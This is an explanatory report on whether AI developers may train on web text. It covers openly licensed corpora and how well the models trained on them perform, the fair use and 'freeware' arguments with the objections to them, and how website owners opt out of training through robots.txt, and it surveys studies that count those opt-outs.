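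The cautious view also creates a problem for text under CC BY, a licence that requires only credit and that GPT-NL accepts. If a model is an adaptation, its developer must credit everyone whose CC BY text went into it. A developer can publish a list of sources, as these projects do, but researchers are still working on how to trace a particular answer to the texts that influenced it.

### How well models trained on this text perform

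Kandpal and colleagues trained two models, called Comma v0.1, on text from Common Pile, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. Each has 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The researchers compared them with models of about the same size that other developers had trained on the same amount of unlicensed text, and added Qwen 3 to show what current methods could achieve. The table gives scores on three of the eleven tests and the average of all eleven.

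| Model | Training tokens | Exam questions (MMLU) | Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | Programming (HumanEval) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comma v0.1-1T | 1 trillion | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 | 53.4 |
| StableLM 7B | 1 trillion | 45.2 | 75.6 | 23.1 | 54.0 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 40.3 | 72.6 | 27.6 | 54.5 |
| Comma v0.1-2T | 2 trillion | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 | 57.4 |
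| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepSeekLLM 7B | 2 trillion | 48.5 | 74.1 | 43.1 | 58.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 36 trillion | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 | 71.3 |

Comma does well on exam questions and programming but poorly on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Without the two coding tests, Comma v0.1-1T drops from first to fifth in average score among the six models trained on a trillion tokens, though it is only about one point behind the leaders.

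These comparisons mix the effect of the text with differences in how each developer trained its model. To isolate the effect of the text, Kandpal and colleagues also trained otherwise identical smaller models, with 1.7 billion parameters, on 28 billion tokens from different corpora. The model trained on Common Pile averaged 40.8, and the one trained on Common Corpus averaged 37.6. Common Corpus was at a disadvantage because the tests were in English and much of its text is not. FineWeb scored highest, at 43.7. Nearly all of its lead over Common Pile came from tests of everyday reasoning, and the two were about level on exam questions. At this scale, using only open text lowered the average by about three points.

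PleIAs trained two smaller models on Common Corpus. Langlais and colleagues describe the results as comparable to those of other models their size, which is accurate for grammar but overstates the other results. On a multilingual grammar test, their model with 1.2 billion parameters scored 0.797, and Google's Gemma 3 1B scored 0.799. On a test of choosing the right ending for a short story from two options, where guessing would score 0.5, the PleIAs model scored 0.526 and Gemma scored 0.594.

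*Anchored Decoding* (2026), a paper on reducing the risk that models reproduce copyrighted text, introduced a more recent model, TinyComma. It has 1.8 billion parameters and was trained on about 170 billion tokens from Common Pile. In the paper's comparison, TinyComma outperformed the other open models of its size but did worse than the larger Comma models and the models the paper calls "risky".

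These results show that a useful language model can be trained without unlicensed text. Comma is about as good as small models that leading developers released in 2023 and 2024. But it is far weaker than the best commercial models of 2026, and none of these papers tests whether open text could produce a model that strong.

The gap of 14 points between Comma v0.1-2T and Qwen 3 does not show whether open text produces a worse model than web text, because Qwen 3 trained on 18 times as many tokens. Kandpal and colleagues say the two models cannot be reliably compared. A fair test would be to train two identical large models, one on open text and the other on the same amount of web text, but this would be expensive.

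The supply of text is the more obvious obstacle. Kandpal and colleagues trained the first Comma model on a trillion tokens, but only about 460 billion were distinct, and they repeated the best sources six times. For the second model, they went through the whole mixture twice, and they expect that so much repetition held it back. If a developer can usefully repeat text three to five times, as Epoch AI assumed, the two trillion tokens of Common Corpus would provide 6 to 10 trillion for training, still less than a third of Qwen 3's total. Langlais and colleagues say that Common Corpus is currently large enough only for small models. This reflects how much more text developers use now than in 2020, when OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens.

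### What open text lacks and what it adds

Comma's low scores on questions about everyday situations match the gaps in its training text. People rarely put an open licence on a personal blog, a post about a football match or a guide to fixing a bicycle. Kandpal and colleagues cite research showing that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on text about such subjects, and say that Common Pile has little of it.

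The Common Pile has very little news, drawn from 20 outlets that include the exiled Russian site Meduza, the Iranian agency Tasnim and a neighbourhood news service in Milwaukee. After cleaning, the news comes to about a quarter of a gigabyte, compared with 661 gigabytes of patents. Van Oort and colleagues also found too little recent information in their public corpus, so GPT-NL's developers added about 25 billion tokens of Dutch text that news publishers and other partners licensed to them privately. GPT-NL therefore doesn't show how well a model trained only on public text would perform.

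Recent books are scarce too, apart from academic ones that publishers release openly. Most novels in these collections are about a century old or more. Age matters more for factual books than for novels. Harvard's scanned collection includes about 35,000 volumes on medicine, most of them probably from before antibiotics. Cargnelutti and colleagues warn users about racist and colonial language in the old books. Langlais and colleagues built a program to filter such language out of their collection, but it will not remove outdated medical advice, such as a chapter on bloodletting, if the wording is inoffensive.

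Open collections also contain much that web corpora miss. Langlais and colleagues compared Common Corpus with the 1,000 largest domains in FineWeb and found that less than 2 percent of pages and 1 percent of domain names overlapped. They collected many PDFs, whereas web crawls mostly pick up ordinary pages, so a crawl may contain only the abstract of a scientific paper that Common Corpus has in full. Common Corpus also includes centuries of newspapers that libraries scanned, many of them hard for a crawler to reach. Open text is therefore useful for adding to web text as well as replacing part of it.

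Common Corpus also has 12.6 billion tokens from old New Zealand and Pacific newspapers, including articles in Māori. Their copyright has expired, but Te Hiku's objection could still apply to them.

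## The "freeware" argument: is published web text free to use?

Developers need no special argument to use public domain or openly licensed text, but to use the rest of the web they need either a licence or a reason to do without one. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, offered such a reason at the Aspen Ideas Festival in June 2024, when the CNBC journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin asked him whether AI companies had effectively stolen the world's intellectual property. Suleyman replied that since the 1990s the "social contract" for content on the open web had been that it was fair use. Windows Central's *Ever put content on the web?* quotes him as saying that "anyone can copy it, recreate with it, reproduce with it" and that such content had been "freeware, if you like".

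Reporters disagreed about whether he was rejecting the charge. SiliconANGLE (2024) wrote that he answered no, but htxt.co.za quoted his first words as "I think that's a very fair argument", which could be a concession or a polite way to begin. He made an exception for websites that explicitly forbid copying for any purpose except search listings.

"Freeware" is a confusing word for what Suleyman meant. It normally refers to software that people can use for free with the owner's permission, though the owner keeps the copyright and often forbids altering or reselling it. Fair use, by contrast, excuses copying done without permission. His answer therefore combines two defences, that website owners agreed to the copying and that their agreement was unnecessary.

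OpenAI (2024) told a UK House of Lords committee, in written evidence dated December 5, 2023, that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted ...", because copyright covers nearly everything people write, including blog and forum posts. It said that training only on books and drawings more than a century old "might yield an interesting experiment" but would not produce systems that meet people's needs. It also said it believed that copyright law does not forbid training.

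The small models trained on Common Pile are far weaker than today's best models, so OpenAI may well be right that a leading model needs copyrighted text. But copyrighted text can be licensed. Openly licensed text is under copyright, and so were the Associated Press articles that OpenAI had arranged to use through a partnership. OpenAI's evidence shows that a developer needs other people's work, and that need is usually a reason to ask for permission.

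The Communications and Digital Committee, which had received the evidence, was dissatisfied with how the British government handled the issue. In 2024 its chair, Baroness Stowell, wrote that the government's reluctance to act amounted to "a de facto endorsement of tech firms' practices".

The companies have since relied more on arguments about international competition. In March 2025 OpenAI (2025) sent the White House proposals for a national AI plan, warning that if Chinese developers could use any data and American ones lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over" (quoted in the Columbia Journalism Review). Okemwa (2026), in *Is "fair use" enough to save Microsoft and OpenAI from the courtroom?*, reports that Microsoft and OpenAI were still relying on fair use that June, when another group of publishers sued them.

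On September 1, 2026, the US Department of Justice sided with OpenAI in the combined copyright lawsuits against the company. Its lawyers told the court that training is fair use, and that if developers had to pay for licences, only the largest technology companies could afford to train models. They took no position on whether a licensing system would be workable (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*). The filing surprised key government agencies, according to *Scoop* (Fischer and Flynn, 2026), and the judge is free to ignore it.

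### The argument in steps

Neither Suleyman nor OpenAI has set out a complete argument, but the case for using web text without permission usually goes something like this:

1. Anyone who publishes a text on the open web invites people to read it.
2. Learning from a text takes nothing from its author.
3. Knowledge belongs to everyone.
4. Training a model is a way of reading published text and learning what it contains.
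5. Therefore, training needs no permission.

People seldom state the fourth step, but without it the first three cover only human readers.

### What publishing invites

The first step is true within limits. A browser has to copy a page to display it, so anyone who puts a page online must accept some copying. Courts have extended this reasoning to search engines. In *Field v. Google* (2006), an author sued because Google kept copies of his web pages and showed them to users. He had known that one line of code would prevent this and had left it out. The court found that he had given Google an implied licence, which is permission given by conduct.

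That reasoning is hard to apply to training. Field knew what Google did with web pages and knew the standard way to refuse. Someone who posted a recipe in 2009 could not have foreseen a chatbot that would answer cooking questions, and had no standard way to refuse that use. Search engines also sent readers to the sites they copied, which gave owners a reason to allow the copying. The U.S. Copyright Office's May 2025 report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, quotes an artist who had put her work online to build a career and felt sick that companies could use it without her permission.

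Suleyman also said that free copying had "been the understanding", which is a claim about what people accept. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, a survey relevant to that claim, asked whether AI companies should be able to train models on publicly available data, such as social media posts and YouTube videos, "without explicit informed consent".

| Group | Respondents | Against | In favour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
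| General public | 212 | 90% | 4% |
| AI practitioners | 76 | 64% | 31% |

These figures are not representative of any country's population. The researchers recruited people in 2025 through university email lists, social media, Reddit and a survey-exchange site, so respondents were self-selected. Most were European, over half were born between 1981 and 1996, and 30 percent of the public group worked in technology outside AI. The survey was available only in English.

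The paper describes the result as opposition to training on copyrighted material without consent, but the question did not mention copyright. "Explicit informed consent" is also a demanding standard, so someone who would accept payment or a simple way to opt out might still have answered no. Answers from 2025 cannot show what people thought in the 1990s. Even so, only eight or nine of the 212 members of the public supported the practice, which is hard to reconcile with a shared understanding that anyone may copy. The practitioners' answers may be stronger evidence, because nearly two thirds opposed a practice that makes their own work easier.

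### Lemley and Casey's case for fair learning

The best defence of training starts from the rule that copyright does not cover facts or ideas, and it does not depend on what website owners agreed to. Lemley and Casey (2021) make this defence in *Fair Learning*, a law review article published before ChatGPT. They argue that people and machines often copy the wording of a work only because they have no other way to reach its ideas. A self-driving car needs photographs of stop signs to learn what a stop sign looks like, and the photographer's choice of lighting is irrelevant to that. In their view, a language system is similarly trained on sentences to learn how people normally put words together.

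Lemley and Casey propose that courts weighing the first two fair use factors should ask what the copier wanted. The case for fair use is weak if the copier wanted the protected expression, and strong if the copier wanted only the facts, ideas or functions. They apply this test to people as well. One of their examples is a lawsuit against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles for the ideas in them. Texaco lost, and they treat the case as an example of copyright reaching material it is not supposed to protect.

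Lemley and Casey also make a practical argument: if every owner could refuse, owners would not get paid, because developers could not use the works at all unless legislators stepped in. Copyright is automatic, so almost everyone creates several protected works a day, most of them worthless. A training set may contain millions of works by people nobody can find.

Copyright scholar Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, supports this with a comparison to music. Collecting societies such as ASCAP manage millions of rights, but he thinks such licensing cannot grow to cover billions. The deals developers have announced cover a tiny fraction of the text they need. Sag also points out that courts allowed search engines and plagiarism detectors to copy whole works because those systems did not ordinarily pass the authors' expression on to the public.

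The licensing argument is strong for anonymous forum posts and weak for large publishers. *The New York Times* is easy to find, and GPT-NL's developers licensed text from news publishers. Books are in between, as the *Bartz* settlement showed. Even Lemley and Casey think it is reasonable for a developer to pay for an existing database if its owner is willing to license it.

### Whether training is like reading

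Lemley and Casey think the fair use question should become "much tougher" if a developer trains a system to copy expression, for example to produce songs in the style of Ariana Grande. This limit matters more now than it did in 2021, because current language models write novels, jokes and news reports, and developers choose training text partly for how well it reads, as Anthropic did with books. That choice doesn't prove that Anthropic was after protected expression, since nobody owns good prose as such, but training a model to write well goes well beyond teaching it what a stop sign looks like.

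Pretraining also makes it harder to separate ideas from wording. A model can get better at predicting the next token by learning grammar or facts that help with many texts, or by memorising one text, and its training score does not distinguish between the two. The experts in *Kadrey* got only short snippets of the plaintiffs' books out of Llama. But the U.S. Copyright Office cites cases in which users got AI systems to produce near-exact film stills and text from news stories, and says such outputs probably infringe copyright.

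The office also rejected the comparison with human learning. Fair use does not excuse everything a person does to learn. A student has to borrow or buy books and may not copy a library's whole collection. People also keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, whereas a developer makes exact copies and produces a system that can write much faster than any person.

*Unfair Learning* (2025), a business law professor's reply to such arguments, contends that if learning excuses a company that copies millions of works, it should also excuse an individual who copies one. Hardly anyone would then have to pay for a book or film again. The individual would even have the better claim because, as the University of Akron's *If AI Can Pirate the Internet, Why Can't You?* summarises the paper, people remember less of the exact wording than a model does and cannot produce hundreds of novels a minute.

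This is a good objection to the claim that learning is always free, but it is weaker against *Fair Learning*, which would already allow more copying by people who only want the ideas. Novel readers generally want the author's expression, so Lemley and Casey could let a scientist photocopy an article without letting everyone download novels. They would then have to explain why a developer that trains a model to write fiction is more like the scientist than the novel reader.

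Even a perfect comparison with reading would leave open how the developer got its copy, which is the point on which Anthropic lost.

### What authors can lose

Copying an article does not use it up, so any loss to the author comes later, if people use the model instead.

Some of the developers' staff expected this. In September 2026 a federal court in New York unsealed documents from the *Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. *New revelations in human & AI ‘Fair Use’ data tug of war* (Parekh, 2026) collects quotations from them. Nick Turley, who led the ChatGPT team, wrote in February 2024 that the company's products were "largely substitutive, period" and would become more so. A year earlier, an OpenAI engineer had predicted that "no matter how prominently we show the links, users won't click". Brent Hecht, director of applied science at Microsoft, wrote in 2023 that people would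 come to see the use of their work as "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions".

Microsoft told the court that Hecht was a research academic with no decision-making role, that it employed him to offer divergent views, and that his memos did not represent the company's position. Turley's statements are harder to dismiss, since he ran the product. But they are predictions and don't measure how many readers any publisher lost. They also concern a chatbot that answers questions about the news, and such a chatbot can compete with newspapers even if its developer licensed every article.

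Defenders of training answer, as Alsup did, that copyright law does not protect authors from competition. Sag and the Justice Department both take this view. *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) summarises the department's position that courts should judge a model's outputs separately from its training. The department called Chhabria's theory of market dilution "deeply flawed".

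This answer changes the second step of the argument from the claim that learning takes nothing from the author to the claim that it takes nothing the author has a right to keep. The judges disagree about whether authors have any right against this kind of competition, so a defender of training cannot assume they have none.

The Copyright Office concluded that some training would qualify as fair use and some would not, depending on how the developer got the text, what the model does and how it affects the market, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. The office preferred to let a licensing market develop before the government intervened, according to Cline Williams' *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The day after the office released its report, the Trump administration moved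 to fire the office's head, Shira Perlmutter. The Justice Department says in a footnote to its filing that her view does not "warrant deference".

### Data as labour

The third step, that knowledge belongs to everyone, is true of facts in the sense that nobody can own them, but it leaves out the work of the people who wrote them down. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues (2018) made this point about online data in general in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* They observed that technology companies treat data as capital, a by-product of people's activity that belongs to whoever collects it. They proposed treating it at least partly as labour, for which the people who produce it could expect pay. They thought this would spread the gains more fairly and give people a reason to contribute better data.

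On this view, someone who spends an evening answering a stranger's programming question has done useful work. The AI developer pays for the chips, electricity and engineers that turn the answer into a product, but doesn't pay the person who wrote it. Microsoft employees used similar language when they debated whether OpenAI's training was the "largest theft of labor in human history".

It is hard to work out what to pay. Suppose a blogger has written a million words, or about 1.25 million tokens, and a developer divides $1 billion equally among the 36 trillion tokens in its corpus. The blogger would receive about $35. A careful reference work may be worth much more per token than a forum argument, but even if payments reflected quality, most individual payments would still be small. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues suggested that people might bargain collectively, as workers do in a union. News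 publishers can do this through trade associations, but anonymous forum users would find it much harder.

### What happens to the digital commons

Developers also need people to keep writing new text. Wikipedia and question-and-answer forums are part of the digital commons, resources that volunteers produce and maintain for anyone to use. Huang and Siddarth (2023) argue in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* that developers depend on these resources, may damage them, and have no established way of giving back.

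The best evidence of damage comes from Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer each other's questions. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona et al., 2024) compared its activity with activity on similar Russian and Chinese forums, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and on mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less helpful at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 percent relative to the others. The quality of posts, as measured by users' votes, did not change noticeably, so the loss was not limited to trivial questions.

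Developers therefore have a selfish reason to care about contributors. Hecht wrote that large models "are a product that destroys its supply chain". Law360's *'Astonishing Theft'* reports that staff at both companies discussed a "doom loop", in which AI tools replace the publishers whose articles the models need.

The Stack Overflow result is a better argument for helping to maintain the commons than for requiring consent, which is what critics of training usually conclude from it. People probably stopped posting because a chatbot answered them faster, and there is little sign that they were protesting against the use of their text. A chatbot whose developer had obtained everyone's permission would have drawn them away just as well. Huang and Siddarth's proposals fit the aim of maintaining the commons. They propose, among other things, that developers should contribute high-quality data to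 it and jointly pay for independent auditing.

### From inheritance to a share

Even if all human writing were a common inheritance, a company would not automatically be free to take it without conditions. When several people inherit a house, one of them usually cannot rent it out and keep all the money. Likewise, an AI company would have at most the same claim to the text as everyone else. That claim might justify reading the text and learning from it, but selling access to the resulting model would need further justification.

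Companies also do not apply the principle to their own products. For years, OpenAI has barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. It has a reason, since it spent a great deal of money on its models, but authors also spent time and money on their work. Someone who believes that knowledge should be free to learn from would have to explain why a model's output should be an exception.

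Some people therefore conclude from the same inheritance that the public is owed something. Bernie Sanders's proposed stock tax is one version of this view, and others want AI systems to be public property outright. At Aspen, Suleyman offered another kind of return. Axios' *New AI hype alert* (2024) quotes his prediction that within 15 or 20 years AI would produce new knowledge at almost no cost, and that it would be "widely open sourced and available to everybody". That would partly repay the public, but it is a forecast, and Microsoft has not promised it.

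A public share is also a separate demand from individual consent, since a tax could compensate the public without asking any author. The artist who felt sick about the use of her work would get the same dividend as everyone else but still couldn't refuse that use. Licences could satisfy authors while giving the public nothing.

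## Website opt-outs: what publishers have said about AI training

Website owners who object to AI training can publish an opt-out signal, usually machine-readable, stating that developers may not train on their content. This statement has legal force in the European Union but is mostly a request in the United States. Researchers who have counted these signals estimate that the share of the web with an opt-out is anywhere from under 1 percent to nearly half, depending on which sites they counted and what they accepted as a refusal.

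### How a website refuses

The oldest signal is a text file called robots.txt. Its format dates from 1994, when site owners wanted a way to direct the first web crawlers, and it became an official internet standard in 2022. An owner who wants to keep out GPTBot, which collects training text for OpenAI, needs two lines:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The first line names a crawler. The second gives the part of the site that crawler should stay out of, and a slash on its own means the whole site. A crawler that ignores the file still gets the pages, unless the owner also blocks it by technical means.

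Robots.txt is poorly suited to AI training because it controls which crawlers visit a site, while owners usually object to how their pages are used. An owner who blocks CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, keeps pages out of many training corpora but also out of an archive that university researchers rely on. To block AI crawlers without also shutting out search engines, owners have to name each one, so a file written in 2023 does not cover a crawler that appeared in 2025. Only the person who controls the site can edit the file, so a poet who posts on someone else's platform cannot use it to opt out. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a new protocol for consent and payment, calls robots.txt "a preference signal being asked to do the work of a licensing system".

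Terms of service can be more precise, because an owner can allow search engines to index the site but forbid anyone to train a model on it. However, the wording varies from site to site, and crawlers have traditionally not read the terms.

Two newer signals refer directly to how content is used. The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDM stands for text and data mining) lets an owner refuse mining in a small file, in a page's code or in the header that the server sends with each page. Few owners have adopted it. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, found that 1 to 173 domains in each of five European countries used such a file to refuse mining. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web traffic for many sites, introduced Content Signals in 2025. These add a line to robots.txt such as `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no`, which permits search engines and refuses training.

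On October 30, 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each promised to honour a shared signal that an Anthropic employee had drafted. To use it, a website owner writes ordinary robots.txt rules under the name `__usage_ai-training`, as if it were a crawler. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, explains that the draft uses a name instead of a new kind of line because Google's software discards lines it does not recognise. The discarded lines presumably include Content Signals. None of the three companies had begun honouring the signal when they made the promise.

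The change could also make some owners lose the opt-out they already have. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Microsoft will stop treating two older page tags as a refusal on March 1, 2027. Anyone who relies on those tags has to switch. Publishers still depend on each company to keep its word, as Abu-Fadel (2026) points out in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*.

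### The opt-out in European law

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work, including a company, to copy it for text and data mining. Mining means any automated analysis of digital text and data that generates information, such as patterns or trends. The permission does not apply if rightholders have "expressly reserved" the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to identify these reservations and comply with them.

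American publishers told Common Crawl that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime", but the EU has set that principle aside for text and data mining. If training counts as mining, a European newspaper that publishes no reservation in effect lets developers train on its free articles.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has not yet ruled on whether the mining exception covers AI training. The question reached the court in a case that Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, brought against Google over its Gemini chatbot. Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the court before it decides, delivered his opinion on November 3, 2026. He considered the questions about training hypothetical, since nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, but he answered them anyway. He thinks the exception generally covers training, according to the court's press release,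 *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). His opinion does not bind the judges, and he warns in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional.

KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) summarises Szpunar's two conditions. First, developers may not collect text from obviously illegal sources, such as shadow libraries, or get around technical barriers. Second, they must respect opt-outs. Anthropic and Meta would fail the first condition because of the pirated books they collected. Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a valid way to opt out, and thinks even a sentence in the terms of service could be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

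That last point could greatly increase the number of valid opt-outs, because language models are good at interpreting terms of service. A company that sells a model for reviewing contracts would have trouble arguing that its crawler cannot interpret the sentence "You may not use this site to train AI."

National courts have disagreed about what counts as a machine-readable reservation of rights. In a German case, a photographer sued LAION, a nonprofit that had compiled a dataset of 5.85 billion image-caption pairs. The Regional Court of Hamburg remarked in 2024 that a reservation in ordinary language might count as machine-readable. The appeal court called the question "disputed" in December 2025, and the Federal Court of Justice will rule on December 17, 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). A Dutch court took a stricter view in October 2024, in a case that news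 publishers brought against a news-monitoring service. Mondaq's *AI and the Redefinition of Law in Code* reports that the judges required a machine-readable reservation for anything published online. The publishers' robots.txt file excluded only certain AI crawlers, and Lawenda notes that the court found this insufficient.

National laws also differ on the form an opt-out must take. German law recognises a reservation for online works only in machine-readable form, Polish law also requires metadata, and Slovak law prescribes no form. The European Commission consulted on a list of accepted protocols in the winter of 2025 to 2026 but had not published one by October. A cautious developer therefore has to look for every kind of signal. Van Oort and colleagues concluded that no available tool could do this with an acceptable error rate. This is one reason GPT-NL's developers used only openly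 licensed pages from Common Crawl.

### *Consent in Crisis*

The best-known count of opt-outs dates from April 2024. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined about 14,000 domains that had supplied text to C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three filtered versions of Common Crawl. Just under 4,000 of these came from combining the 2,000 domains with the most tokens in each corpus. The other 10,000 were a random sample of domains that appear in all three. The study used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to track each site's robots.txt file and terms of service month by month from January 2016.

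"Consent in Crisis" counted text as restricted by robots.txt if its domain completely blocked at least one crawler run by any of five AI developers, Common Crawl or the Internet Archive. By April 2024, this applied to more than 5 percent of the tokens in C4 and more than 28 percent of the tokens from C4's largest and best-maintained sources. A year earlier, only about 1 percent of the tokens in the three corpora it studied had been restricted. Terms of service restricted 45 percent of C4.

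The 5 percent and the 28 percent differ because large sites objected far more often than small ones. Among the largest sources of the three corpora, nearly 45 percent of the text from news sites was restricted, up from 3 percent a year earlier. Most of the smaller sources were shops, blogs and organisations' websites, and few of their owners had changed their files.

The 45 percent figure comes from sites' terms of service. Terms counted as a restriction if they ruled out crawling or AI, whereas a robots.txt file counted only if it closed the whole site to a crawler. Many sites had forbidden crawling or commercial reuse for years, and terms that mention generative AI became common only in 2024. If a magazine had an old ban on automated copying in its terms and an open robots.txt file, its text counted as restricted under its terms and unrestricted under robots.txt. Longpre and colleagues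 found that the two often contradict each other. The 45 percent is therefore the share of text from sites that objected to copying in some way, and only some of those objections were about AI.

The 28 percent also overstates what most developers would have lost by obeying robots.txt, because it includes sites that blocked only OpenAI. Among C4's largest sources, sites that blocked OpenAI supplied 25.9 percent of the tokens. The figure was 13.3 percent for Anthropic, 9.8 percent for Google's AI crawler and 4.1 percent for Meta. Meta's figure was probably lower more because few site owners had heard of its crawler than because they trusted the company.

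### Lawenda's count of five countries

Lawenda, a researcher at a supercomputing centre in Poznań, by contrast counted every site equally. In October 2026 he crawled all the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domains on lists drawn from Common Crawl. Of the 3,445,751 that responded, 45,837 published an opt-out, or about 1.3 percent. The rate ranged from 0.70 percent in Germany to 3.82 percent in the Czech Republic.

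Lawenda mainly wanted to know who had written the signals. Website builders, online shop platforms and hosting companies often generate robots.txt files for their customers from recognisable templates. By matching files to these templates, he worked out that the default settings of platforms and hosts produced between 15 and 78 percent of the opt-outs, depending on the country.

| Company | How its opt-out works | Share of its sites that carry it |
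| --- | --- | --- |
| IdoSell (Polish shops) | On unless the owner changes it | 95.2% |
| Shoptet (Czech shops) | On unless the owner changes it | 60.3% |
| Cloudflare | Off unless the owner switches it on | 0.32% to 2.09% |
| Squarespace | Off unless the owner switches it on | 0.19% |

Shoptet accounts for most of the Czech total. Archived copies of 25 of its shops show that its opt-out line appeared on nearly all of them between August and September 2026, apparently through a single software update. Without that line, the Czech rate would fall from 3.82 to 0.84 percent, close to Germany's. Someone who compared the two countries' rates without knowing about Shoptet might conclude that Czechs dislike AI training much more than Germans do.

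Lists drawn from Common Crawl also miss many of the sites that opt out, because Common Crawl obeys robots.txt and rarely archives a site that blocks its crawler. Lawenda could measure this gap in Slovakia, where the registry publishes all registered domain names. In a random sample of 10,000 of them, 4.30 percent of the reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.94 percent on the Common Crawl list, so the list missed about a third of the opt-outs. The other four countries' registries do not publish their domains, so the gap there is unknown. Longpre and colleagues largely avoided this problem because the crawls behind their three corpora ended by June 2023, before most owners had begun to block AI crawlers.

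### Why the two studies fit together

Suppose a corpus draws on 1,000 sites, and the ten largest supply 30 percent of its text. If five of those ten and 1 percent of the others opt out, the opt-outs cover about 1.5 percent of the sites but almost 16 percent of the text. Longpre and colleagues' headline figures measure the share of text, while Lawenda's measure the share of sites.

When both studies count sites, their results are much closer. Lawenda reports that only 3.4 percent of the random domains in *Consent in Crisis* had restrictive rules, which falls within his own range. He also found that popular sites opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as other sites in the same country. The table combines his figures with several earlier counts he cites.

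| Sites counted | Date | Share refusing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German sites on the Common Crawl list | October 2026 | 0.7% |
| Random domains from three corpora | 2024 | 3.4% |
| Czech sites on the Common Crawl list | October 2026 | 3.8% |
| The million most visited sites in Chrome, GPTBot only | 2025 | 10.6% |
| The 2,000 largest sources in the corpora | 2024 | 26.5% |
| German sites among the world's 10,000 most popular | October 2026 | 31.3% |
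| Leading news sites in ten countries, OpenAI only | End of 2023 | 48% |

The definitions vary from row to row, so small differences mean little, but the rate clearly rises with the size and prominence of the sites.

Longpre and colleagues found that terms of service restricted 45 percent of C4's text, while Lawenda estimates that at most 0.092 percent of sites in any country he studied opt out in their terms pages. Lawenda counted only terms that refuse text and data mining or AI training, which excluded older bans on crawling. He also weighted all sites equally, so a small plumbing firm, which has little reason to write such a clause, counted as much as a national newspaper.

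### What silence means, and whose choice a default is

Nearly 99 percent of the sites that Lawenda reached on his lists had no opt-out. European law treats the lack of an opt-out as permission to mine, but it is poor evidence of what the owners want. At most about 2 percent of owners switch on an opt-out themselves, but most leave it on when a platform has done it for them. IdoSell and Cloudflare have different customers, but a difference in their opinions could hardly explain a gap that large, and most owners probably never looked at the setting.

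Some owners may stay silent deliberately because they want chatbots to mention their business and worry that any restriction will make it harder to find. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) cites research showing that a small but growing number of popular sites explicitly invite AI crawlers. But the survey *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* found strong opposition, so it is unlikely that nearly all silent owners approve. Longpre and colleagues take no position on whether a missing restriction implies consent.

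Inertia also makes opt-outs weaker evidence of what publishers want. If a shop owner in Brno has never opened the settings page, the refusal in the shop's robots.txt file is Shoptet's decision. Lawenda calls this "delegated consent". The owner may not hold the rights to the product descriptions either, because the manufacturer may have written them.

It is still unclear whether such a default is legally valid. The directive refers to uses that rightholders have "expressly reserved", which suggests that a rightholder made a decision. But rightholders often act through others. In the LAION case, the Hamburg appeal court attributed an image agency's reservation to the photographer because the agency held a licence from him and acted under a contract. A shop owner also has a contract with Shoptet and can change the setting, but Shoptet does not need a licence to the shop's text, whereas an agency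 needs one to sell photographs.

One practical reason to honour defaults anyway is that a developer sees only the file and cannot tell whether the owner chose a line deliberately or the platform inserted it. If the law let developers disregard defaults, they would have to guess which owners meant what their files contain, and they would have a financial interest in guessing that few did. Respecting an unintended refusal also does little harm, since an owner who wants to be in the training text can change the setting. Platforms could remove much of the doubt by asking each new customer. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked the owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers.

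### Whether crawlers comply

An opt-out does nothing if crawlers ignore it. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) tested whether they do by placing different robots.txt files on the researchers' own servers and recording how bots behaved. Compliance varied by type of bot and was lower for stricter rules. The test covered bots that identified themselves, so it may overstate compliance, because a company that wanted to ignore robots.txt could disguise its crawler as an ordinary browser.

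Common Crawl's crawler usually seems to stay away from sites when asked. In Lawenda's Slovak sample, 2.75 percent of the sites missing from Common Crawl's list blocked its crawler, compared with 0.35 percent of the sites on the list. However, Longpre and colleagues report that most automatic crawlers ignore terms of service.

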